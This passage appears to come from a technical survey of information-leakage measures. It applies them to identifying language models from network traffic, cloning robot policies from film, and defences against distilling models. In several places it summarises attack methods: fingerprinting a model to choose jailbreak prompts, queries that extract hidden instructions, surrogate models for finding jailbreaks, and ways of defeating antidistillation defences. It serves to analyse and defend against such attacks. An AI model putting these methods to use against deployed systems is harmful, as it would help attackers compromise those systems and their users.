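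The prior is what the observer believes before recording anything, here a probability of 1/3 for each model. The posterior is what the observer believes afterwards, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(x\mid y)=\frac{P(x)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The probability of observing a small burst from model A is $1/3\times1=1/3$, and from model C it is $1/3\times1/2=1/6$. Small bursts therefore occur half the time, and two thirds of them come from A.

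| First burst | How often it occurs | A | B | C | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet recorded | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.585 |
| Small | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.918 |
| Medium | 5/12 | 0 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.971 |
| Large | 1/12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Weighted by how often each burst occurs, the entropy left after the observation averages 0.864 bits. Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy,

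$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

which here is $1.585-0.864=0.721$ bits.

### Two programs that leak almost the same number of bits

Mutual information was the standard measure of leakage for some years. Smith argued against it in 2009 using two short programs, reproduced in the lecture slides for Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025). Suppose each program handles a random 64-bit key that unlocks the robot's lid, and an observer sees its output. The first program outputs the whole key if the key is divisible by eight, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always outputs the last nine bits of the key.

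One key in eight is divisible by eight, and for those keys the first program removes all 64 bits of uncertainty. For the other keys, its output only rules out the multiples of eight, which removes $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. The mutual information is therefore

$$\tfrac18\times64+\tfrac78\times0.193\approx8.17\text{ bits}$$

The second program leaks 9 bits, so by this measure it is slightly worse. But someone who observes the first program can guess the whole key slightly more than one time in eight. The second program leaves 55 bits unknown, so the chance of guessing the key is about one in 36 quadrillion. If a company ran the first program on 80 robots with different keys, a thief could expect to open about ten of them. Mutual information does not reflect this difference because it averages a few complete disclosures with many harmless outputs.

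### The chance of guessing correctly

Smith proposed measuring the threat directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance that an observer guesses it in one try, which is the probability of its likeliest value. Min-entropy leakage compares the average vulnerability after the observation with the vulnerability before it:

$$\log_2\frac{\sum_y P(y)\max_x P(x\mid y)}{\max_x P(x)}$$

With the three models, the observer's chance of naming the right one rises from $1/3$ to

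$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac5{12}\times\tfrac35+\tfrac1{12}\times1=\tfrac23$$

The chance doubles, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit.

Min-entropy leakage is based on a single guess. Smith's paper also describes a program that always outputs all but the last three bits of the key. Its min-entropy leakage is almost exactly the same as that of the program that reveals one key in eight, because a single guess succeeds one time in eight with either program. But an attacker who can try eight keys will always find the right one when the program omits three bits, while the extra tries hardly help with the other program.

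An attacker who can try any number of keys may care more about how long the search will take. Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2024), in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage*, study how far an observation can reduce the expected number of guesses. This average can also mislead. The program that reveals one key in eight reduces it by only about 23%, because the search is still very long for the other seven eighths.

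### What a guess is worth

To cover different kinds of attacker, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage. A gain function $g(w,x)$ gives the value to the attacker of choosing action $w$ when the secret is $x$. Before the observation, the best action is worth

$$V_g=\max_w\sum_x P(x)\,g(w,x)$$

After the observation, the attacker chooses the best action for each posterior, and $V_g$ is the average value of those choices. The g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of this value to the value of $V_g$ before the observation. The gain function can give credit for a close guess, a guess at part of the secret or a correct guess within several tries. The earlier limit on how often an eavesdropper may come close to a private learner's number bounds a value of this kind.

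Suppose the attacker has a prompt for each of the three models that works only on that model, and a general prompt that works half the time on any of them. A successful attack is worth $300. Without an observation, the best choice is the general prompt, worth $150 on average. After a small burst, the best choice is the prompt for model A, worth $200 on average. The prompt for model B is best after a medium burst, when it is worth $180, and after a large one, when it is worth $300. Averaged over all bursts, the attack is now worth $200, so the g-leakage is $\log_2(200/150)$, or 0.42 bits. If the general prompt always worked, the recording would be worth nothing to this attacker, although the mutual information would still be 0.72 bits.

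The difference between the two values is often more useful than their ratio. Here the difference is $50, so recording is not worthwhile for an attacker if it costs more than that. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one user's password. For an attacker who wants the whole list, the chance of guessing it rises from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$. For an attacker who wants any one user's password, the chance rises from $2^{-10}$ to 1. The leakage measured by the ratio is 10 bits in both cases, but the first change is negligible and the second is severe. Alvim and colleagues acknowledge that differences can also mislead, since an increase from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, though both are increases of 0.3.

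*Source-level reasoning* (2024) applies gain functions to program code. Its rules convert the attacker's gain after a program runs into an equivalent expression that applies before it starts, so a programmer can work out the risk from the code.

### When nobody knows what the observer wants

A designer may not know which secret an observer is after. Secure Shell, a protocol for controlling a remote computer, sends each keystroke immediately, so packet timing depends on what the user types. An eavesdropper wants to learn the password from these timings, but the relationship between the two is too complicated for a designer to write down.

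Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore consider every discrete quantity that depends on $X$, even if the dependence is partly random. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can multiply the chance of guessing any such quantity. Despite the infinite number of possibilities, it has a simple formula:

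$$\mathcal L(X\to Y)=\log_2\sum_y\max_x P(y\mid x)$$

In the three-model example, the highest probabilities of a small, medium and large burst across the models are 1, 3/4 and 1/4. They add up to 2, so the maximal leakage is 1 bit. Whatever the observer wants to guess about the model, such as which company built it or whether it is vulnerable to a certain prompt, the observation at most doubles the chance of a correct guess.

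The only prior information the formula uses is which secrets are possible, so it helps a designer who does not know how much the attacker already knows. Issa and colleagues also prove that the result is the same for an observer who gets several guesses, accepts an approximate answer or decides what to guess only after seeing the record.

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be many times larger. If the secret is a single random bit and the observation is wrong 45% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.007 bits and the maximal leakage is about 0.14 bits.

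The following table gives all four measures for the programs that handle a 64-bit key. For g-leakage, the attacker gains only if one of their eight guesses is the key.

| Measure | Question it answers | Whole key, for one key in eight | Last nine bits | All but the last three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much uncertainty does the observation remove on average? | 8.17 bits | 9 bits | 61 bits |
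| Min-entropy leakage | How much likelier is a correct guess in one try? | 61 bits | 9 bits | 61 bits |
| g-leakage | How much more is the attacker's best action worth? | 58 bits | 9 bits | 61 bits |
| Maximal leakage | How much likelier can any guess related to the secret become? | 61 bits | 9 bits | 61 bits |

Maximal leakage still averages over observations, so a designer who relies on it accepts the risk of a disastrous observation that is rare enough. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate from data when some secrets are rare. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows roughly with the number of possible observations divided by the probability of the rarest secret. With 1,000 possible observations and a rarest secret of probability 1/1,000, this ratio is a million.

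### Why 3.02 bits gave 87% accuracy

In the traffic benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the observer had to recognise one of ten equally likely models and so started with $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits of uncertainty. The sizes of the bursts in the replies leaked an estimated 3.02 bits, which leaves 0.30. Fano's inequality turns this remainder into a limit on accuracy. If a classifier is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

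$$H(M\mid X)\le h_2(P_e)+P_e\log_2 9$$

where $M$ is the model, $X$ is now the observed traffic and $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that could remain after the classifier's guess. The observer doesn't know whether the guess is wrong, which accounts for the first term, or which of the other nine models is correct if it is, which accounts for the second. At an error rate of 3.15%, the two terms are about 0.20 and 0.10 bits. They add up to the 0.30 bits that remain, so no classifier could be right more than about 97% of the time.

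The classifier that Pouryousef and colleagues trained on these features was right 86.85% of the time. A better one would not necessarily reach the 97% ceiling, which is attainable only if the observer is always 97% sure of one model and considers the other nine equally likely. If the observer is instead certain 70% of the time and considers two models equally likely the other 30%, the remaining uncertainty is still 0.30 bits, but the best possible accuracy is 85%.

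The benchmark may be closer to this second case, because the smallest bursts came in only eight sizes across the ten models. If each model's size never varied and two pairs of models shared a size, this one feature would leak 2.92 bits. Fano's inequality would then give an upper bound of 95.6% on accuracy, but an observer using only this feature could achieve at most 80%, because they would have to guess between the two models in each pair.

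Estimation error may also account for some of the gap. Pouryousef and colleagues used WeFDE, a tool that Li, Guo and Hopper introduced in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017). They removed features that nearly duplicated others, then treated the rest as independent for any given model. If those features still overlapped, the estimate counted some information twice. They also used the training prompts to estimate leakage but new prompts to measure accuracy. They attribute the gap to the looseness of the inequality and the limited data, and warn against treating it as a measure of how far the classifier is from the best possible one.

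More generally, bits do not convert into accuracy at a fixed rate. The time gaps between reply packets leaked 1.68 bits and gave 59.4% accuracy, while packet and data rates leaked 1.25 bits and gave only 31.65%. The bound from Fano's inequality can also be much looser than in these cases. For a program that outputs the last five bits of a random 32-bit number, it puts an observer's chance of guessing the number at no more than 19%, when the true chance is one in 134 million.

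### Adding up many observations

A passive observer who learns little from one packet can go on recording. Suppose the secret is one of 1,000 equally likely values, or 9.97 bits, and each observation leaks at most 0.01 bits of mutual information. Then $N$ independent observations leak at most $0.01N$ bits, so removing all the uncertainty takes at least 997 of them. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use a form of Fano's inequality to allow for some error. To identify one of $K$ equally likely secrets with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of observations must satisfy

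$$N\ge\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2K-1}{I}$$

where $I$ is the leakage per observation. In the example, being right 90% of the time takes at least 797 observations.

This calculation assumes that the secret stays the same and that, for any given secret, one observation does not affect another. Kaneko and Baldwin write the total leakage as exactly $N$ times the leakage of one observation, but this product should be an upper bound. If the two were equal, 2,000 observations would leak 20 bits about a secret that contains only 9.97 bits.

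The minimum also doesn't show how the leakage is distributed. Suppose a fault reveals the whole secret one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. Its mutual information is just under 0.01 bits per observation. After 100 observations, the observer has nearly a 10% chance of knowing the secret, but needs about 2,300 for a 90% chance of seeing the fault. Limiting maximal leakage to 0.01 bits per observation would rule out this fault, which has a maximal leakage of almost 1 bit per observation. Under that limit, 100 independent observations can at most double the chance of a correct guess, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

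Correlation between observations can make the total leakage smaller or larger than the calculation gives. Successive frames of film mostly repeat each other, so 1,000 frames may leak hardly more than one. Observations that share the same noise can instead leak more together than the sum of what each leaks alone. Suppose a server hides the length of each token by adding a random number of bytes to its packet, but picks that number only once per connection. One packet size reveals little, but an observer with two can subtract one from the other, which cancels the padding and gives the exact difference between the token lengths. A small leakage per packet therefore does not guarantee a small total.

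Changing the secret also limits how much an observer can learn about each value. If the company picks a new, unrelated value after every 100 observations, the observer in the example never learns more than 1 bit about any of them.

### What carries over from queries to watching

Kaneko and Baldwin developed their bounds for attackers who query a language model to extract its hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers or recover text that its owner tried to delete by unlearning. Leakage adds up over independent observations regardless of who chose the inputs, so this result also applies to a passive observer. A limit on the leakage from the most revealing possible query also covers a passive observer, who sees only ordinary inputs and will usually learn less from each one.

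The paper's main formula is less reliable. It sets the minimum number of queries at $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ for any kind of secret, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $I$ is the number of bits leaked per query. But if a yes-or-no secret determines the reply exactly, one query leaks 1 bit and reveals the secret without error, whereas the formula would require ten queries for an error rate below one in 1,000. The bound for $K$ possible secrets does not have this problem.

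The experiments also suggest that leakage helps a passive observer less than an attacker who can adapt. In tests on seven models, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries needed against the leakage per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. Attackers who revised their queries in response to the replies had average slopes between −1.03 and −0.97. For attackers who only tried paraphrases of prepared instructions, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more leakage helped them little or not at all.

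Like the attackers who used paraphrases, a passive observer can't adapt the inputs. But those attackers ignored some of what the model revealed, including the probabilities it assigned to tokens, so an observer who analysed everything in the record might benefit more from extra leakage than they did.

### Fidelity, precision and loss

Many experiments report a measure that is easier to obtain than bits, commonly fidelity, which is how often a surrogate responds as the target does. If the delivery robot drives straight on in 95% of recorded states, a surrogate that always predicts "straight on" has 95% fidelity, even though its predictions carry no information about when the robot goes straight and when it turns. If the robot can only stop or go, a surrogate that is always wrong has zero fidelity, but reversing its answers gives a perfect copy. High fidelity in ordinary states also does not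 guarantee a useful attack, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed.

Precision is more relevant to an opponent who must choose which systems to attack. Suppose the opponent can exploit one of the ten models in the benchmark, but only one service in 1,000 runs it and the rest run the other nine. If the burst-size classifier spread its errors evenly, it would correctly flag 86.85% of the services running the exploitable model and wrongly flag 1.46% of the others. Only about 5.6% of the flagged services would run the exploitable model.

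The flag would still make it 56 times as likely as before that the service runs the exploitable model. Mutual information would obscure this improvement, because even perfect identification could leak no more than the initial uncertainty about whether a given service runs the model, which is only 0.011 bits.

For the system's owner, the most relevant measure is the loss from the best attack that the observation permits. This is the attacker's value $V_g$ after the observation, with gain defined as damage. Ranking leaks by how much they increase this loss can give a different order from ranking them by mutual information. In the game where a guard covers one of two targets, suppose an insider reveals today's placement. If the guard covers each target on half the days, this leaks 1 bit and raises the average loss from 1.5 to 2. If the guard covers the more valuable target 75% of the time, it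 leaks only 0.81 bits but raises the average loss from 0.75 to 1.5. The smaller leak therefore adds more loss (0.75 rather than 0.5), although the total loss is still lower.

Researchers can calculate the best attack in a simple game, but nobody knows the best attack on a real robot. An experiment on a robot can therefore measure only the loss from attacks that somebody has thought of.

### Why a failed attack proves little

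A successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage. The attack computes its guess from the record, and no computation can add information about the secret that the record lacks, so the record leaks at least as much as the guess does. For example, the classifier that used burst sizes raised the chance of correctly identifying the model from 10% to 86.85%, so those sizes have a min-entropy leakage of at least $\log_2 8.685$, or 3.12 bits, under the benchmark's conditions. A failed attack gives a lower bound of about zero, which is uninformative because leakage is never negative.

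The same record can look harmless or dangerous depending on the attack. Behzadan and Hsu's shortest record of a DQN agent was nearly useless for crafting input changes. But an attack using value estimates learned partly from that record removed nearly all of the agent's score. This result assumes that the attacker could always induce the chosen action.

Li and colleagues, who built WeFDE, calculated that a classifier's low accuracy reveals little about how much information leaks. When a classifier must recognise one of 100 equally likely websites and is right 5% of the time, its answers may leak anywhere from 0.06 to 6.36 bits, out of a possible 6.64. The high figure is possible because a classifier can be consistently wrong, for instance by always confusing a site with the same few others. At 95% accuracy, the range is only 0.33 bits wide.

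They also found unusually high leakage from WTF-PAD, a defence that disguises web traffic with dummy packets. Other researchers then identified websites with 90% accuracy despite this defence. In this case, the leakage estimate was a better guide to the defence's weakness than the failure of earlier attacks would have been.

These estimates can also be too low. WeFDE examines 3,043 hand-picked features, and *DeepSE-WF* (2022) points out that such a list may miss traffic characteristics that a successful attack could use.

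An upper bound on leakage has to be derived from the channel itself. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible observations. If a server pads every message to one of 16 sizes, the size of a single message leaks at most 4 bits, no matter what classifier an attacker later builds. Timing leakage is harder to bound this way because the gap between two packets can take far more than 16 values.

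## How leakage is limited and what the limits cost

A designer can limit leakage by making the system less predictable, publishing less, or adding noise to what it publishes. All of these have drawbacks. Padding uses extra data, batching makes text arrive in bursts, decoy queries increase the number of queries a learner must make, and a guard who randomises which target to protect leaves the more valuable one unguarded on some days. How much these measures protect the system depends on what the observer wants and how cleverly they analyse what they have recorded.

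### Random actions with a limit on the loss

Behzadan and Hsu suggest that an agent could frustrate copying by choosing some of its actions at random, as long as none of them costs too much. They call the idea constrained randomisation of policy. The agent finds the action $a^*$ with the highest value, then picks at random among all actions $a$ that satisfy

$$Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)\le\Omega_{\max}$$

where $\Omega_{\max}$ is the largest loss the owner will tolerate. Suppose that at some corner the delivery robot values going straight on at 10, bearing left at 9.8, bearing right at 9.7 and stopping at 6. With a limit of 0.5, it picks among the first three and loses about 0.17 on average.

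The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, as the accompanying text makes clear. It allows an action only if the loss is at least $\Omega_{\max}$, so a robot that followed it literally would choose between going straight on and stopping, and would lose 2 on average.

Even with the inequality corrected, the condition limits only the loss at each step, while the text asks for a limit on the total loss. This is because $Q$ assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every later step. If the robot gives up $\Omega_{\max}$ every time, the total can reach $\Omega_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 for a limit of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99. To guarantee a total loss of at most 0.5, the owner would have to set the limit at 0.005, and the robot in the example could then only go straight on.

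If the robot picks at random, with equal probability, among the tolerable actions, no amount of film shows which of them it values most. But the film does show which actions the robot never takes, which are the damaging ones. Where only one action is tolerable, the robot always does the same thing, so the film also shows where a mistake would do damage. This kind of randomness would therefore probably hinder a competitor who wants an efficient copy more than an attacker who wants to induce a bad action. Behzadan and Hsu did not test the idea, and they say that choosing the limit would first require a model of how a copy's accuracy depends on the number of observations.

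### Experts whose blended record misleads

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, tried to make the copy itself useless. The owner trains several policies, called experts, and picks one at random for each journey. That expert stays in charge until the journey ends. An observer who doesn't know which expert is acting, and who clones the record in the usual way, gets a blend of them:

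$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of expert $i$, and $w_i(s)$ is the probability that this expert is in charge when the system is in state $s$.

A blend of good policies can perform very badly. Suppose the robot must visit 20 doors around a square and return to its starting point. One expert always goes clockwise and the other always goes anticlockwise. Either one reaches all the other doors in 19 moves. If the recorded state includes the robot's position but not its direction, the record shows it turning each way equally often at every door. The clone then wanders back and forth, and takes 190 moves on average to reach them all.

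Here the protection costs the owner nothing, because both directions are equally good. Most tasks are less convenient, so Zhan and colleagues train the experts to maximise

$$J=\mathbb E_{\text{ensemble}}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\text{clone}}[r]$$

where $r$ is the return and $\beta$ sets how much performance the owner will sacrifice to harm the clone. The clone does not exist during training, so they simulate it by drawing a new expert at every step.

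Two experts were tested on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent started on a random square, lost 1 point per step and tried to reach a corner. An optimal policy scored −9 on average. With $\beta=0.6$, a pair of experts scored −15.27, and a clone trained on a million recorded steps scored −45.18. The clone took about three times as many steps as the experts, which themselves took about 70% more than an optimal policy. The experts had learned detours and, on some squares beside the goal, to stay put.

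Ordinary pairs of experts gave no such protection, as the averages over several runs show.

| How the researchers trained the pair | Score of the pair | Score of its clone |
|---|---|---|
| To perform well and spoil the clone | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Only to perform well, stopping at a similar score | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Only to perform well, stopping much earlier | −44.59 | −44.52 |

The defence fails if the observer uses history. In the example of the 20 doors, the previous frame shows which way the robot is going, and a clone that uses it can copy either expert perfectly. When the experts are harder to tell apart, the clues build up. If one expert turns left at a certain kind of junction 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, a single left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert by nine, and two multiply them by 81. Switching experts at every step would remove these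 clues, but the robot would then behave exactly like the bad clone.

Zhan and colleagues tried training experts against a simulated observer with a memory. The resulting experts were either optimal or crippled, and in both cases the observer's clone did about as well as the expert. They concluded that an observer with a powerful enough model should be able to imitate any policy. Someone filming through a window gets the necessary history without extra effort, because film keeps its frames in order.

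The study also measured only how well the clone performed the task. A clone that navigates badly might still help an attacker, for example by showing which streets the robot sometimes uses.

### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Unlike a robot's movements, some of what a language model writes can be hidden from observers. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that users of its o1 models would see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. Its reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and the wish to monitor reasoning that hadn't been trained to look acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training on the reasoning, and objected as a developer who builds software on such models.

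Withholding reasoning can make a copy much worse. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine ways of altering a model's replies before a copier used them. The copier trained a student model on unfiltered replies to 10,000 prompts. When the replies contained only final answers, the student solved 31.4% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% when it learned from full replies. The student did not get worse at programming, probably because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning.

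None of the other eight defences had a large effect. A student that learned from heavily paraphrased replies scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly better than with no defence. Replacing 30% of the replies with plausible wrong answers lowered the student's conversation rating from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 but hardly affected its mathematics or programming. A real service that did this would also give its customers wrong answers.

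Commercial services usually return more than a bare answer, and a copier can exploit the extra output. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, a student model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries scored 16.4% on a mathematics test. When another model first expanded these into full reasoning, the same student scored 52.4%.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that even a crude expansion can be enough. They gave the summaries and answers to a weak model that had no special training for the task, and trained a student on the reasoning it produced. They then trained the student further on problems whose answers a computer could check. In a test with open models, these students did worse than students trained on the original reasoning before this further training, but there was almost no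 gap afterwards. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini were similar. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

The copier in these experiments chose the questions, but expansion and practice both happen on the copier's own computers. Someone who only downloads other people's conversations could do both if those conversations included enough suitable problems.

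Providers could also shorten the answers, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that this would hurt honest users just as much. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a copier who wants to train on it. Still, summaries reportedly stop a model from revealing passwords it has memorised, and they give copiers some extra work.

### Reasoning that is bad to learn from

A provider that wants to show the reasoning can try to make it less useful for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the model picks each token. They don't know which student a copier will train, so they use a smaller model, the proxy, to represent it. They make a second version of the proxy by moving its parameters a small step $h$ in the direction that makes it worse at some task, such as mathematics. The teacher, as they call the protected model, then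 picks the next token $x$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\frac{\log p_{P'}(x)-\log p_P(x)}{h}\right)$$

where $p_T$, $p_P$ and $p_{P'}$ are the probabilities under the teacher, the proxy and the worsened proxy. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. If the worsened proxy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, training on that token should push a student in the same harmful direction.

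Suppose the teacher would normally pick one token 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, with $\tau=1$. If the second term is −1 for the first token and +1 for the other, the probabilities become 35% and 65%. This can make the teacher less accurate, because it now often picks a token it would otherwise rarely pick.

In the original tests, the teacher could still answer 70% of the problems correctly while students trained on its reasoning did worse than if they had never trained on it. Making the teacher more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

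In these tests, the copier trained on every reply exactly as it arrived. Three later studies gave the copier more freedom. Javaheri and colleagues let it practice after copying. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of queries and the features the service offered. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) let the copier give more weight to the replies that helped it most.

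| What the copier does | Extra access to the teacher | Effect on the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes repetitive passages (Libon and colleagues) | None | Copying helps the student again wherever the teacher keeps at least 70% accuracy |
| Gives useful replies more weight (Allouah and colleagues) | None | Student's score rises from 34% to 52%, compared with about 57% without a defence |
| Practises on checkable problems afterwards (Javaheri and colleagues) | None | Low and mild settings lose almost all their effect |
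| Asks twice as many questions or more (Libon and colleagues) | More queries | Student recovers almost fully at the three weakest settings |
| Makes every reply begin with "First" (Libon and colleagues) | Control over how a reply starts | Student gains about five more percentage points |

Someone who has only published transcripts can't query the teacher model again or choose how its replies start. They can still remove repetitions, weight the replies and train further without access to the teacher.

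Stronger settings do more lasting damage to the copy but also damage the product. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, the setting whose effect survived practice reduced the teacher's performance by 86%. Even the low setting reduced it by 10%, which they think would be too much for a commercial service.

Allouah and colleagues also measured the cost in time. On school-level mathematics problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87.2% to 82.1% and made its replies take 2.9 times as long to generate. They propose a cheaper method that picks tokens with probability proportional to

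$$p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_P(x)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is now the weight given to the proxy. This favours tokens that both models find plausible, so the teacher shows less of what only it knows. It took 1.6 times as long as normal generation, with a teacher accuracy of 81.6%. A student that weighted the replies scored 49%, slightly lower than with the slower defence.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people can still follow the reasoning. Some of the protected replies repeated one word line after line, which is bad for customers and makes the defence easy to spot and filter out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore designs its defence with detectability in mind, while *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) edits the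 reasoning after the model has written it. This reduced students' scores on a general knowledge test to about 10%, which is close to guessing, but Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can make the reasoning significantly worse to read.

These experiments measure a defence's success by the student's test scores. But an attacker who wants a surrogate for finding jailbreaks needs a student that resembles the teacher, even if it is bad at mathematics. In the earlier jailbreak experiments, training on ordinary replies to harmless instructions was enough to increase this resemblance. A defence designed to make the student worse at mathematics might do little to prevent that.

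### Differential privacy for a stream of outputs

The defences so far come without a guarantee against a cleverer observer. Differential privacy provides one, but for a different secret: the data of individual people. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

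With $\varepsilon=1$, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.72. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the record was included can become at most 73% sure either way. This holds whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power they have.

A system that keeps learning publishes many outputs, and an observer can compare them, as in the attack on public recommendation lists. Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum extended differential privacy to this situation in 2010. Under continual observation, the guarantee covers the whole sequence of outputs, and the two datasets being compared are streams that differ in one event.

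Suppose the delivery company publishes a running total of the pharmacy parcels delivered in a district, and updates it 1,024 times. Without noise, anyone who sees the total rise at a particular stop learns that the household there received a pharmacy parcel. If the company added fresh noise to every total, the noise in each would have to be about 1,024 times as large as for a single total, because a parcel delivered at the first step raises all 1,024 totals by one.

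The tree counter needs much less noise. It divides the 1,024 steps into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and keeps one noisy sum for each block. A parcel delivered at step 300 counts towards the block that contains only step 300, the block for steps 299 to 300, the block for steps 297 to 300, and so on up to the block for all 1,024 steps. There are 11 block sizes, so each parcel affects 11 sums, and the company adds Laplace noise with scale $11/\varepsilon$ to each sum.

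The company publishes each total by adding up a few blocks that don't overlap. The total after step 300, for example, combines the blocks for steps 1 to 256, 257 to 288, 289 to 296 and 297 to 300. Each total uses at most ten blocks. With $\varepsilon=1$, each block's noise has a standard deviation of $11\sqrt2$, or about 15.6, so the error in a published total has a standard deviation of at most $15.6\sqrt{10}$, or about 49.

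A simpler method adds noise once to each step's count, then sums the noisy counts. Each parcel affects only one count, but the noise in the total grows over time.

| Method, with $\varepsilon=1$ | Largest typical error, 1,024 steps | Largest typical error, about a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 1,448 | About 1.5 million |
| Noise on each step's count | 45 | 1,448 |
| Tree counter | 49 | 133 |

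For 1,024 steps, the tree counter is no better than the simple method in the worst case. It does better in longer streams, because its error grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of steps, while the simple method's error grows with the square root. With either method, the same error matters more when the count is small. An error of 49 hardly matters in a total of 5,000 parcels, but makes a total of 60 almost useless.

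The guarantee in this example also covers only a single parcel, rather than everything a customer receives. If a customer receives 20 pharmacy parcels, the factor of $e$ becomes $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, which is no protection. To protect all 20 together at the original level, the company would need 20 times as much noise.

Differential privacy would not stop anyone from copying the robot. If the company trained the robot with this guarantee, even years of film of it could reveal little about whether any one past delivery was in the training data. But the film would still show how the robot behaves, and an attacker could train a surrogate on it. The guarantee is designed to preserve lessons that many records support, such as which kinds of obstacle to stop for, which are the lessons an attacker wants. Zhan and colleagues make the same distinction between private training methods and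 their own attempt to protect a policy.

### Why it matters who sees the random choice

Adding noise to a count is equivalent to choosing at random among several ways of reporting it, such as the true count, one more or one fewer. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) uses this equivalence to compare random choices that the opponent can see with hidden ones. An opponent who sees the choice can subtract the noise and recover the true count.

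*Information Leakage Games* analyses a game in which a defender chooses among channels and the opponent's payoff is the information that leaks. In one example, there is a secret bit and two programs. One program outputs the bit, possibly flipped by a number that the attacker knows, and the other outputs the opposite of the first. For a delivery robot, the secret could be whether there is a parcel inside, which a light on the lid signals to staff. Green means loaded under one scheme and empty under the other.

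If the robot is loaded half the time, the observer's chance of guessing correctly is as follows.

| How often the company uses the first scheme | Observer does not see which scheme is in use | Observer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 100% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 100% |

Either scheme on its own reveals everything, yet an even mixture reveals nothing as long as the choice stays hidden. In an ordinary game, a random mixture of two options that are each worth 1 to the opponent is also worth 1. In a leakage game it can be worth less, because the mixture itself confuses the opponent. Alvim and colleagues prove that the general rule is

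$$V\Big[\pi,\sum_i\mu_i C_i\Big]\le\sum_i\mu_i\,V[\pi,C_i]$$

where $\pi$ is now the observer's prior belief, $C_i$ are the channels, $\mu_i$ is the probability of choosing each one, and $V$ is the vulnerability of the secret after an observation. The left side is the vulnerability when the choice is hidden and the right side when it is visible.

If a passive observer will see which channel is used, randomising leaks the average of what the channels leak, so the company does at least as well by always using the least leaky one. Randomising can still help against an active attacker who has to commit to an input before seeing the choice. In another of their examples, each of two programs reveals a secret bit completely for one input and not at all for the other, and the revealing input differs between the programs. An attacker who knows the program in advance always learns the bit, but one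 who must choose the input first guesses it correctly only 75% of the time.

Hiding the choice makes the system harder to run. Staff need to know the current scheme to read the light, so the company must send it to them over a channel that the observer can't read. The company must also change the scheme often. If it chooses once a day, someone who sees a single parcel go in can read the light correctly until midnight.

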